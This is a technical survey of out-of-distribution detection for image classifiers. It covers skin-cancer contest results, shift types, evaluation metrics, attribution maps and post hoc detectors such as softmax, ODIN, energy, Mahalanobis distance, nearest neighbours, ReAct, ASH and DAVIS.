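# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs at test time, and whether explanations can flag them

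## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what an attribution map shows

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input differs from the model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even an input unlike anything it was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the name to 2017 and lists related tasks, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition. Most detectors compute a number from the model's output or internal activations. Some researchers instead use attribution maps, which mark the parts of an input that contributed most to the output, and ask whether an unusual map can flag an unusual input.

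In a 2019 skin-cancer contest, 64 teams built classifiers from 25,331 close-up photographs of skin covering eight diagnoses (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*). The organisers tested the classifiers on 8,238 new images, some of which showed conditions outside those eight diagnoses, namely scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. These made up 2,047 of the test images, about a quarter, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. The teams knew the test would include such conditions, and their classifiers could label them "not trained". On average, the 25 best entries gave that answer for only 11% of the images that called for it, the same rate as guessing at random among nine answers. They gave 47.1% of those images a malignant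 diagnosis, most often basal cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues suspect colour was the reason, because this carcinoma is pink, as are most scars and inflamed patches. A clinic that acted on these diagnoses would have ordered many unnecessary biopsies.

The task is hard for people too. In one comparison, dermatologists recognised 26% of such images and the algorithms recognised 6%. Some later work on the same data avoids the problem. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* drops the unknown images and evaluates on the remaining 6,191. This is a fair way to measure eight-class accuracy, but it doesn't show what the system would do with an image of a scar.

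### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Each training example pairs an input $X$ with its label $Y$ and comes from some joint distribution $P(X,Y)$. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from this distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one.

An unfamiliar input can differ from the training data in its label or its appearance. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has no label for, like the scar in the skin contest. Under covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, and give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set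 Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. A driving system trained only on daytime traffic without bicycles would face both if it met a bicycle after dark. For medical imaging, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists the imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group as factors that can change the appearance.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble it, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For the skin classifier, eczema is near and a photograph of a bus is far. These two categories roughly divide a continuum, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces them with graded levels, measuring how far a test image lies from the training set in meaning and, separately, in appearance. The two categories are still useful, because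 results on far-OOD inputs are a poor guide to results on near-OOD ones. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that specialised OOD scores helped noticeably with far-OOD inputs but only marginally with near-OOD ones, which a dermatology clinic will see far more often.

Whether a shift is semantic or covariate depends on which properties of an input count as its meaning, and that depends on the task. Snow is background in a dataset of animals, so a new snowy scene is covariate shift there. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* observes that "snow" is itself a label in ImageNet-21K, a very large labelled image collection, so the same change counts as semantic there. Yang and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining an OOD input as one that the model cannot generalise to, or that its builders do not want it to generalise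 to. Builders of an ordinary image classifier want it to recognise a dog in a sketch, but builders of a medical classifier may prefer that it decline any image that departs from the training conditions, even if the diagnosis is one of its labels.

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify covariate-shifted images. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) finds three conventions in the literature. Some researchers count all such images as ID, some count them all as OOD, and some sort them by a finer criterion, such as whether the model classifies them correctly. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues for the ID convention because a good model should cope with changes in appearance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shift ranges from harmless noise to artefacts that make the task impossible,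 and that nobody has a universal rule for where robustness should end. That seems right. Calling both kinds of shift OOD does no harm as long as researchers report the kind of shift with each experimental result, since the same detector can look excellent or useless depending on whether a sketch of a dog counts as OOD.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, or shifted

The designer of a test-time warning has to decide whether it should flag an unfamiliar input, a wrong prediction, or a shift across a whole batch of inputs. People often treat these as the same thing.

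If an input belongs to a class outside the model's list, every available answer is wrong, and *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) builds this into its definitions. Under covariate shift, an OOD input can still have a right answer. ImageNet-C, for example, consists of ordinary ImageNet photographs to which researchers added noise, blur and similar damage, and a network trained on clean photographs still classifies many of them correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares seven detectors on such images and reports that the correctly classified ones tend to get scores similar to those of images from unknown classes. When the threshold was set to reject 75% of the unknown-class images, all seven discarded significantly more correct answers on the altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

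Examples of ID inputs with wrong answers are easier to find. In the skin contest, the top 25 entries misclassified an average of 14% of melanomas as ordinary moles, a much worse error than biopsying a scar. Melanoma was one of the eight trained classes, and the test images came from centres that had also supplied training images, so a perfect OOD detector would not have flagged them.

Hard images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. The best entry reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for each class) of 82.0% on the images from Vienna and 58.8% on those from Barcelona, which were messier and closer to what clinicians see. Combalia and colleagues count shifted distributions among the causes of lower accuracy, but both cities contributed training data, so the gap is weak evidence about accuracy on images from a source absent from the training data.

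*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the wrong-prediction target a formal shape. Let $f$ be the model and let $\Omega(x)$ be the true answer for input $x$. The scope of the model is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly when $x$ falls outside $D_f$, which depends on the network $f$. If a team replaces the network and keeps the training data, the same inputs are OOD, but the set of wrong answers changes, and so does the ideal monitor.

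Improving OOD detection can leave the detection of errors on familiar inputs unchanged or make it worse. Li and colleagues trained the same small network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was slightly more accurate and better at separating the photographs from handwritten digits, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers on ordinary photographs were wrong. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also reports that, across a range of medical datasets, methods with a record of better OOD detection did not reliably catch more errors on familiar images. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) complained that the two problems developed in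 separate research communities with separate tests, although both communities state the same goal of catching a classifier's failures in real use.

Li and colleagues propose checking first whether the input is in-distribution and, if it is, whether the predicted label is trustworthy. Each check has its own score and threshold, and the system accepts an answer only if both checks pass. One method can supply both scores, but the best score for the first check may not be the best for the second.

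A distribution shift can only be detected across a batch, because a single image has no distribution. Suppose a change in referral rules raises the share of melanomas among a clinic's incoming images from 2% to 10%. Each image is as familiar as before, so a detector that checks them one at a time has nothing to flag. The data are still OOD under the definition in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), which counts any difference between the whole training distribution and the whole test distribution. Conversely, one scar among ten thousand lesions barely changes the averages but still gets a wrong diagnosis. Hodge and colleagues want an operator to watch for both individual samples and trends within sets of samples, and these tasks need different statistics.

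### From raw scores to a decision

A neural classifier ends in one raw score per class, the logit. Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on input $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers that behave like probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the classes on the model's list, so the resulting probabilities always add up to 1. Given an image of a scar, the model has to divide all of the probability among eight diagnoses, none of which is correct.

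Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. With three classes, for example, one input might have logits of 10, 7 and 6, and another 1, −2 and −3. The first input activates the top class far more strongly, but softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Those gaps are identical, so both inputs get a highest class probability of 0.94. This is one reason some detectors use the logits directly, or use activations from earlier layers.

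Any such reading can serve as a detection score, a number $s(x)$ that the operator compares with a threshold $\tau$. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the operator accepts $x$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise. Some methods use the opposite sign, so that a high score means OOD, but this matters only when comparing papers. In this report, confidence means any score read from the model's output, such as the highest class probability.

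Researchers usually summarise a detection score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD images, so four pairs are in the right order. The ID image at 0.6 scores higher than the OOD image at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

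AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but an operator has to pick one. FPR95, the other common figure, is the share of OOD inputs that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, and a "positive" here is an accepted input, not an alarm. With only three ID images, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all three, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.6. At 0.6, the OOD image at 0.7 is accepted and the one at 0.3 is rejected, so FPR95 is 0.5, even though the AUROC of 0.83 looked decent.

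The same two measures can be used for detecting wrong predictions, with correct and wrong predictions in place of ID and OOD inputs. A score can separate one pair of groups well and the other badly, so an AUROC is nearly meaningless without the names of the two groups.

### How software produces an attribution map

An attribution map gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the model's output. For images, it is usually a heat map laid over the picture. Much of the work on the subject uses five methods, four of which are concisely defined in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). All five start from a chosen class $c$, normally the one the model predicted.

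**Input gradients.** The simplest map takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel:

$$M(x) = \left|\nabla_x S_c(x)\right|$$

A large value means that a tiny change to that pixel would move the score a lot. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. But the derivative only describes how the score behaves close to $x$, so a feature that has already pushed the score as high as it will go can have a gradient near zero.

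**Integrated Gradients.** This method deals with the problem by starting from a neutral baseline image $\bar{x}$, often plain black, and moving in a straight line to the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how much each pixel changed:

$$M_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The pixel values then add up to the difference between the class score on the real image and the score on the baseline.

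**Grad-CAM.** Here the map comes from inside a convolutional network, an image model whose layers hold stacks of small grids, or channels, each responding to some visual pattern at each position. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in a grid of $W \times H$ positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight for it, then adds up the channels with those weights and keeps the positive part:

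$$w_k = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The map is as coarse as the grid, so software stretches it to the size of the picture, which makes Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

**LIME** computes attributions without gradients. It divides the image into patches, hides random selections of them, and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear model to these scores, giving more weight to versions closer to the original image. Each patch's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution.

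**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added to the input, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so SHAP approximates the average from a sample.

LIME and SHAP query the model on images with pieces missing, and Integrated Gradients queries it on dimmed ones. These images are unlike the training data, so even the map for an ordinary photograph depends partly on how the model behaves out of distribution. This makes it harder to separate "normal" maps cleanly from "abnormal" ones.

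### The intuition under test

*GAIA* (2023), which turns attribution gradients into a detection score, describes the idea behind this line of work. A well-trained network's attribution map picks out a familiar object, but when the input belongs to none of the network's classes, the network still predicts one and the map for that prediction is scattered and meaningless. The paper's example is a network trained on ImageNet that is given a wildlife photograph from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. If this pattern holds generally, a bad explanation is what *GAIA* calls "a direct alarm". Adebayo and colleagues had already listed OOD inputs, under the heading of test-time contamination, among the bugs that explanations might help diagnose.

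Software makes an attribution map by taking the class the network has already chosen and computing derivatives or hiding patches, and the formulas above return a map for every input. The network does not justify its answer, so the fact that people who bluff usually have trouble justifying theirs is not evidence that a wrong class will produce an incoherent map. Whether it does has to be tested, and the scar suggests how it could fail to. If the classifier calls a scar a carcinoma because the scar is pink, then a map that highlights the pink patch is accurate about the model, but it is also compact and centred on the lesion, just like the map for a real carcinoma.

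*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the idea. It builds on guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, that separates checks on the input, on the output, and on the model's internal representation of the situation. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the internal features that should support that output are missing, and the paper proposes discarding the prediction in that case. A tidy-looking map is not enough for this check, because missing features are informative only if someone has already established which features the output relies on.

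The looser version would help an operator only if maps on OOD inputs differed from maps on ID inputs in a way that a formula can capture, and by more than maps already vary between an easy ID image and a cluttered one. The difference would also have to track what the operator wants to detect, since a score that flags every blurred photograph is a nuisance if the model classifies blurred photographs correctly.

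The difference would also have to contain information that confidence lacks. This is the hard part, because the map and the confidence come from the same network and often from the same logits. If the scores in the six pairs were confidence, then confidence ranked five pairs correctly and failed on one, where the ID image scored 0.6 and the OOD image 0.7. A score computed from attribution maps that ranked the same five pairs correctly and failed on the same one would also have an AUROC of 0.83, but it would add nothing. To be useful, it would have to rank the 0.6 image above the 0.7 image while keeping the other five pairs in the right order, and it would have to keep making such corrections on images that weren't used to design it.

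## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's outputs and features

People who already have a trained classifier normally try post hoc detectors first, since these compute a score without retraining the network. The detectors that take the least computation need only the network's output. If they miss too many unfamiliar inputs, the next step is to look at the features inside the network. Retraining with examples of unfamiliar inputs comes last because it takes the most computation. For all the scores below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

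### Maximum softmax probability

The oldest of the standard detectors is simply the probability of the predicted class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c(x)$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using a classifier's maximum softmax probability to detect both OOD inputs and wrong predictions. This method requires no training data, no extra pass through the network, and no tuning beyond the threshold.

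The score can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when it is misleading as the chance of a correct answer. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. But real digits mostly got probabilities even closer to 1, so a random digit still outscored a random noise image 90% of the time. The score also separated right answers from wrong ones on ordinary test images, with an AUROC of 0.97 for the digits and 0.87 for CIFAR-100.

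Their weakest result came from a program that labels parts of speech, which they trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on tweets and blog posts. The AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for those from blogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper. The program's top probability for the blog words averaged 93%.

Part of the trouble is that the exponential in the softmax turns a modest gap between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a probability of 0.993. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that the confidence can also become arbitrarily high for inputs far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the logits change linearly once an input has moved far enough in one direction, so the gaps between them usually keep growing and the top probability approaches 1.

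Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called this score a general-purpose baseline that was not easy to beat, and later results support that description. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared many detectors on 44 networks trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using five sets of OOD images. The softmax score had an average FPR95 of 52.7%, so it missed about half of the OOD images. Several later, more elaborate scores did no better.

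### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the top probability but changed how the network arrives at it. Their detector, ODIN, first divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature:

$$p_c(x;T) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Liang and colleagues tried values up to 1,000, at which all the probabilities are nearly equal and only the tiny differences between them matter. A first-order expansion shows what those differences measure. With $K$ classes and a top logit of $S_{\max}$,

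$$\max_c p_c(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K^2 T}\sum_c \big(S_{\max}(x) - S_c(x)\big)$$

At a high temperature, the softmax score depends on the sum of the gaps between the top logit and all the others, while at a temperature of 1 it depends almost entirely on the logits closest to the top one. For example, suppose one input has logits of 6, 3 and −10, and another has logits of 6, 2 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the second input scores higher, 0.965 to 0.953, because its next-highest logit is further from the top. At a temperature of 1,000, the first scores higher, 0.3354 to 0.3342, because its gaps add up to 19 and those of the second add up to only 8.

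ODIN's other ingredient is a small change to the image itself:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x;T)\big)$$

This nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. The nudge tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between the two groups. The detection score is the top probability on $\tilde{x}$ at the same temperature. Computing it takes a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass. The gradient is closely related to the one used in the simplest attribution map, so OOD detectors used input gradients years before anyone proposed using the map itself to detect OOD inputs.

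ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on DenseNet, a convolutional network, with the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar data. The reduction was smaller on a Wide ResNet, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Liang and colleagues tuned the method on 1,000 images set aside from each OOD dataset, choosing the $T$ and $\varepsilon$ that gave the lowest FPR95. A clinic doesn't have 1,000 examples of inputs it fails to anticipate. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning appears unimportant, which would make this less of a problem, but the method has also performed poorly on newer networks. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, reran it on networks trained on ImageNet. It improved on the plain softmax score on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with an average FPR95 of 54.0% against 65.5%. It was much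 worse than softmax on Swin-B, a more recent transformer, at 85.6% against 61.3%.

### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no choice of temperature can recover it. Logits of 10, 5 and 4 and logits of 5, 0 and −1 both give a top probability of 0.991. Liu and colleagues proposed a score that keeps the level:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{S_c(x)}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

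The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so the network already computes everything the score needs. The energies for the two sets of logits are about −10.01 and −5.01, so the first input looks far more familiar than the second.

The logarithm of the top probability equals $E(x) + S_{\max}(x)$. For the first input this is −10.01 + 10, and for the second it is −5.01 + 5, so both come to −0.01. A familiar input tends to have a higher top logit and a lower energy than an unfamiliar one, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between the inputs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network assigned a probability of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 for the test image and 7.11 for the house number.

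The energy score lowered that network's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. On one of those two, the house numbers, FPR95 fell from 48.5% to 35.6% while AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.910. Most of the improvement was therefore near the 95% threshold rather than across the whole ranking.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy marks a rare input, but this seems too strong. Their derivation shows that training tends to lower the energy of training examples. But adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes the energy by that amount and leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine the energy level that the score relies on. Anyone using the score has to check, for each network,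 whether that level separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

How energy compares with softmax varies from one network to another. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, energy averaged an FPR95 of 53.0%, no better than softmax. Hassan and colleagues found energy much better than softmax on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network (50.3% against 78.1%), and much worse on Swin-B (78.5% against 61.3%). In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes and found energy slightly better on far-OOD images but worse on near-OOD ones (60.2% against 54.8%).

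Energy is also a poor guide to mistakes on familiar inputs that the classifier can't clearly assign to one class. Suppose the skin classifier scores melanoma and an ordinary mole almost equally, and its three largest logits are 10, 9.9 and 0. The top probability is 0.52, which is low enough to suggest that the diagnosis may be wrong. The energy is −10.64, which makes the lesion look even more familiar than the clear-cut case with logits of 10, 5 and 4. The lesion is familiar, but a team that wants to catch wrong diagnoses should keep the softmax score.

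### Disagreement among networks or altered copies

All of these scores trust one network's reading of one image. An alternative is to train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they agree. With $M$ networks, let $p^{(m)}$ be the probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar p$ their average. A common measure of disagreement is

$$D(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

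where $H$, the entropy, is largest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. The detection score is $-D(x)$.

Suppose two networks each have two classes, and one outputs (0.9, 0.1) while the other outputs (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and $D$ is 0.37. If both networks had output (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same but $D$ would be zero. The disagreement in the first case suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer for this input, while the agreement in the second suggests that the input itself is ambiguous.

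An ensemble of $M$ networks requires $M$ training runs and $M$ passes per image. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, mention dropout as a way to get a similar uncertainty estimate with less computation. Dropout switches off random units in a single network, and repeated passes with different units off stand in for separate networks.

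A single network can also give conflicting outputs for several altered copies of the same image. Capelli and colleagues describe an early method based on this, Feature Squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels, smooths the image or removes noise, and then measures how much the output changes. Its designers built it to detect adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes that force a wrong answer, and it works only if the filters suit the attack.

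An unfamiliar image has no such fragile change to filter out. If a network calls a scar a carcinoma because it is pink, blurring the image slightly won't change the answer, because the scar will still be pink. Ten networks trained on the same photographs may well have learned the same shortcut, and would then all give the same wrong answer.

### Mahalanobis distance

The network computes the logits by multiplying its last layer of features, a vector $\phi(x)$, by a matrix of weights. For a skin classifier with eight diagnoses and 1,024 features, that matrix has eight rows, so the features can change in at least 1,016 independent directions without changing any logit. An unfamiliar image could differ from the training data in any of these directions, which is the clearest reason to expect the features to contain information that confidence lacks.

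The natural thing to measure is how far the features lie from those of the training images. Ordinary distance is a bad choice because some features vary much more than others. Müller and Hein trace the standard remedy to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. It computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features spread around those averages. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

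$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a class has its average at the origin and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the average. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared coordinate by its variance, so it is 4/4 = 1 for the first point and 4/0.25 = 16 for the second. The first point is one standard deviation from the average, which is unremarkable, while the second is four standard deviations away because it lies along a feature that varies much less.

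The method needs one pass over the labelled training data and has nothing to tune. It assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution and that all classes spread in the same way. The results are very good when this holds, but can be poor when it doesn't, even on an accurate network. Müller and Hein compared SwinV2-B with a vision transformer trained with augreg, a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularisation. SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%), but its FPR95 on NINCO, a set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, was 58.2%, against 31.3% for the other transformer.

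They attributed the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features followed the assumed distribution, vectors from the same class would have nearly the same length, because random variation averages out over a thousand dimensions. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely within and between classes, and longer vectors got larger distances whether or not the image was familiar. Plain images produce weak responses, so their vectors are short and their distances small. This explains why the detector accepted uniformly black or single-coloured images, a failure others had noticed.

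Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2}$$

Normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction of the features counts. The class averages and the covariance also come from the normalised features. On SwinV2-B, this lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also fixed the black-image problem. The original score had failed 10 of 17 simple noise tests on that model, and the new one failed none. Across the 44 networks, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, the lowest of any method compared.

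Normalising can make detection worse, because feature length can be informative on some networks. Three of the 44 networks did slightly worse, and two of these were augreg transformers whose feature lengths already matched the fitted distribution well. A practitioner can check for this match before normalising, as Müller and Hein did, by drawing random vectors from the fitted distribution and comparing their lengths with those of the real training features.

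A related fix subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training images, which is meant to remove whatever makes an image unusual in general and keep what makes it unusual for its class. This relative score averaged 41.8%, and 38.9% with normalised features, so normalising helped more than the subtraction did.

Some researchers leave out Mahalanobis distance. Hassan and colleagues do so because, they argue, inverting the covariance matrix takes a lot of computation and the gains are limited. Müller and Hein's results contradict the claim of limited gains, at least for normalised features. The objection about computation also seems weak, since the inversion happens only once, before deployment. With 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, scoring an image then takes about two million multiplications, far fewer than a large image network already performs.

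### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance can mislead when a class's features don't form a single cluster. Suppose a clinic photographs moles with two cameras and the features of one class split into two clusters. The class average lies in the gap between them, where there are no training images, and an OOD image that landed there would get the best possible score.

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this because it assumes no shape. It stores the normalised features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to the $k$-th closest:

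$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\big\lVert \hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi_{(k)} \big\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector. Setting $k$ above 1 prevents a single unusual training image from making unusual inputs near it look familiar. The method needs no labels, but it has to store the training features and search them for each input. Storing 1,024 features for each of a million training images takes about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

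Its results depend heavily on what the OOD images look like. On ResNet-50, Hassan and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 16.1% for close-up photographs of textures and 78.3% for the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Müller and Hein's average over 44 networks was 48.9%, a little better than softmax and much worse than either version of Mahalanobis distance. A drawback of making no assumptions is that the method weights every direction in feature space equally, including those that vary a lot without being informative.

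### Clipping and pruning activations

Other detectors alter the features and then hand them back to the network's last layer to produce new logits, from which they compute the energy. ReAct (2021) clips them. It caps every activation at a constant $b$, usually a high percentile of the activations on training data:

$$\phi_i^{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \min(\phi_i(x),\, b)$$

Capping activations should help detect unfamiliar images because these images often activate a few units very strongly, and those few can raise a logit by themselves. The cap removes most of that increase and barely changes the ordinary activations of a familiar image.

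ASH prunes instead. For each image it sets all but the largest activations to zero, and in its most common variant it multiplies the survivors by a factor that depends on how much it removed:

$$\phi_i^{\text{ASH}}(x) = \begin{cases} \phi_i(x)\, e^{A/B} & \text{if } \phi_i(x) \text{ survives} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the sum of the activations before pruning and $B$ is the sum afterwards. If the activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and ASH keeps the top half, then $A$ is 10, $B$ is 7, and the survivors grow by a factor of about 4.2. Neither method needs retraining or an extra pass, though both have a setting to choose.

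On the ResNet-50 that Hassan and colleagues tested, ReAct reduced the average FPR95 from 59.1% with energy alone to 34.6%, and ASH reduced it to 25.9%. On Swin-B, however, ASH let through 99.5% of the OOD images. Its AUROC there was 0.165, far below chance, meaning that in about five out of six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, it gave the unfamiliar image the higher score. An operator could flip the sign of the score, but would first have to test on OOD images to know that this was necessary.

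Hassan and colleagues blame the design of newer networks, which use different normalisation layers and smoother activation functions than older convolutional networks. This is plausible because ASH's scaling factor makes most sense when every activation is zero or positive, as it is after a ReLU. The factor is a ratio of sums, and it no longer measures how much the pruning removed once many activations are negative.

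But architecture can't be the whole explanation. Müller and Hein also tested a publicly available ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, on which ASH had an FPR95 of 80.3% and ReAct 99.4%. The two papers used partly different OOD images, but the softmax score's FPR95 differed by only about 7 percentage points between them, so the images are unlikely to account for a 65-point difference in ReAct's. The way each network was trained is a more likely cause. A published result for "ResNet-50" may therefore be a poor guide to how a method will perform on the ResNet-50 that a practitioner has downloaded.

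### What pooling and the last layer leave out

Every feature-based method so far starts from the final feature vector. In a convolutional network, this vector contains only the average of each channel's grid of activations. Hassan and colleagues argue that this averaging, called global average pooling, discards information that would help detect unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose one channel has the activations 1, 1, 1 and 1 at its four positions, and another has 4, 0, 0 and 0. Both average to 1. But the second has a maximum of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.73, while the first has a maximum of 1 and no spread at all. DAVIS, their method, either replaces the average $\mu_k$ of channel $k$ with its maximum or adds a multiple of its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

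$$\phi_k^{\text{DAVIS}}(x) = \mu_k(x) + \gamma\,\sigma_k(x)$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the first channel stays at 1 and the second becomes 4.46. The new features then go into an existing score such as energy or nearest neighbours. The network still classifies from the original features, so its accuracy doesn't change. On ResNet-50, the extra computation is less than 0.1%.

To choose $\gamma$ without any OOD data, they added noise to familiar images and used the results in place of unfamiliar ones. This gave a $\gamma$ of 0.5 for older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and 2 for newer ones. The procedure is more realistic than ODIN's, but noisy photographs are only one kind of unfamiliar input.

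DAVIS helped most where older methods had performed poorly. On Swin-B, it lowered the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 69.1% to 37.2%. On ResNet-50, the best existing method was SCALE, a descendant of ASH that rescales activations without pruning them, and DAVIS improved it only from 24.8% to 22.8%. The paper's headline reductions are relative, so its 25% reduction on Swin-B is a fall of about 12 percentage points, from the best earlier figure of 49.6% to 37.2%.

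The results for DAVIS warrant caution. The main comparison shows its best pairing with an existing score, and the best partner differs between older and newer networks. Hassan and colleagues also tried the median and the entropy, which often gave an FPR95 above 95%, so support for using the maximum and the standard deviation comes from experiments rather than a general theory of pooling. The method doesn't apply directly to early vision transformers, which have no pooling step. Near-OOD images also remained hard to detect. On Swin-B, DAVIS with nearest neighbours accepted 59.0% of them, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier method.

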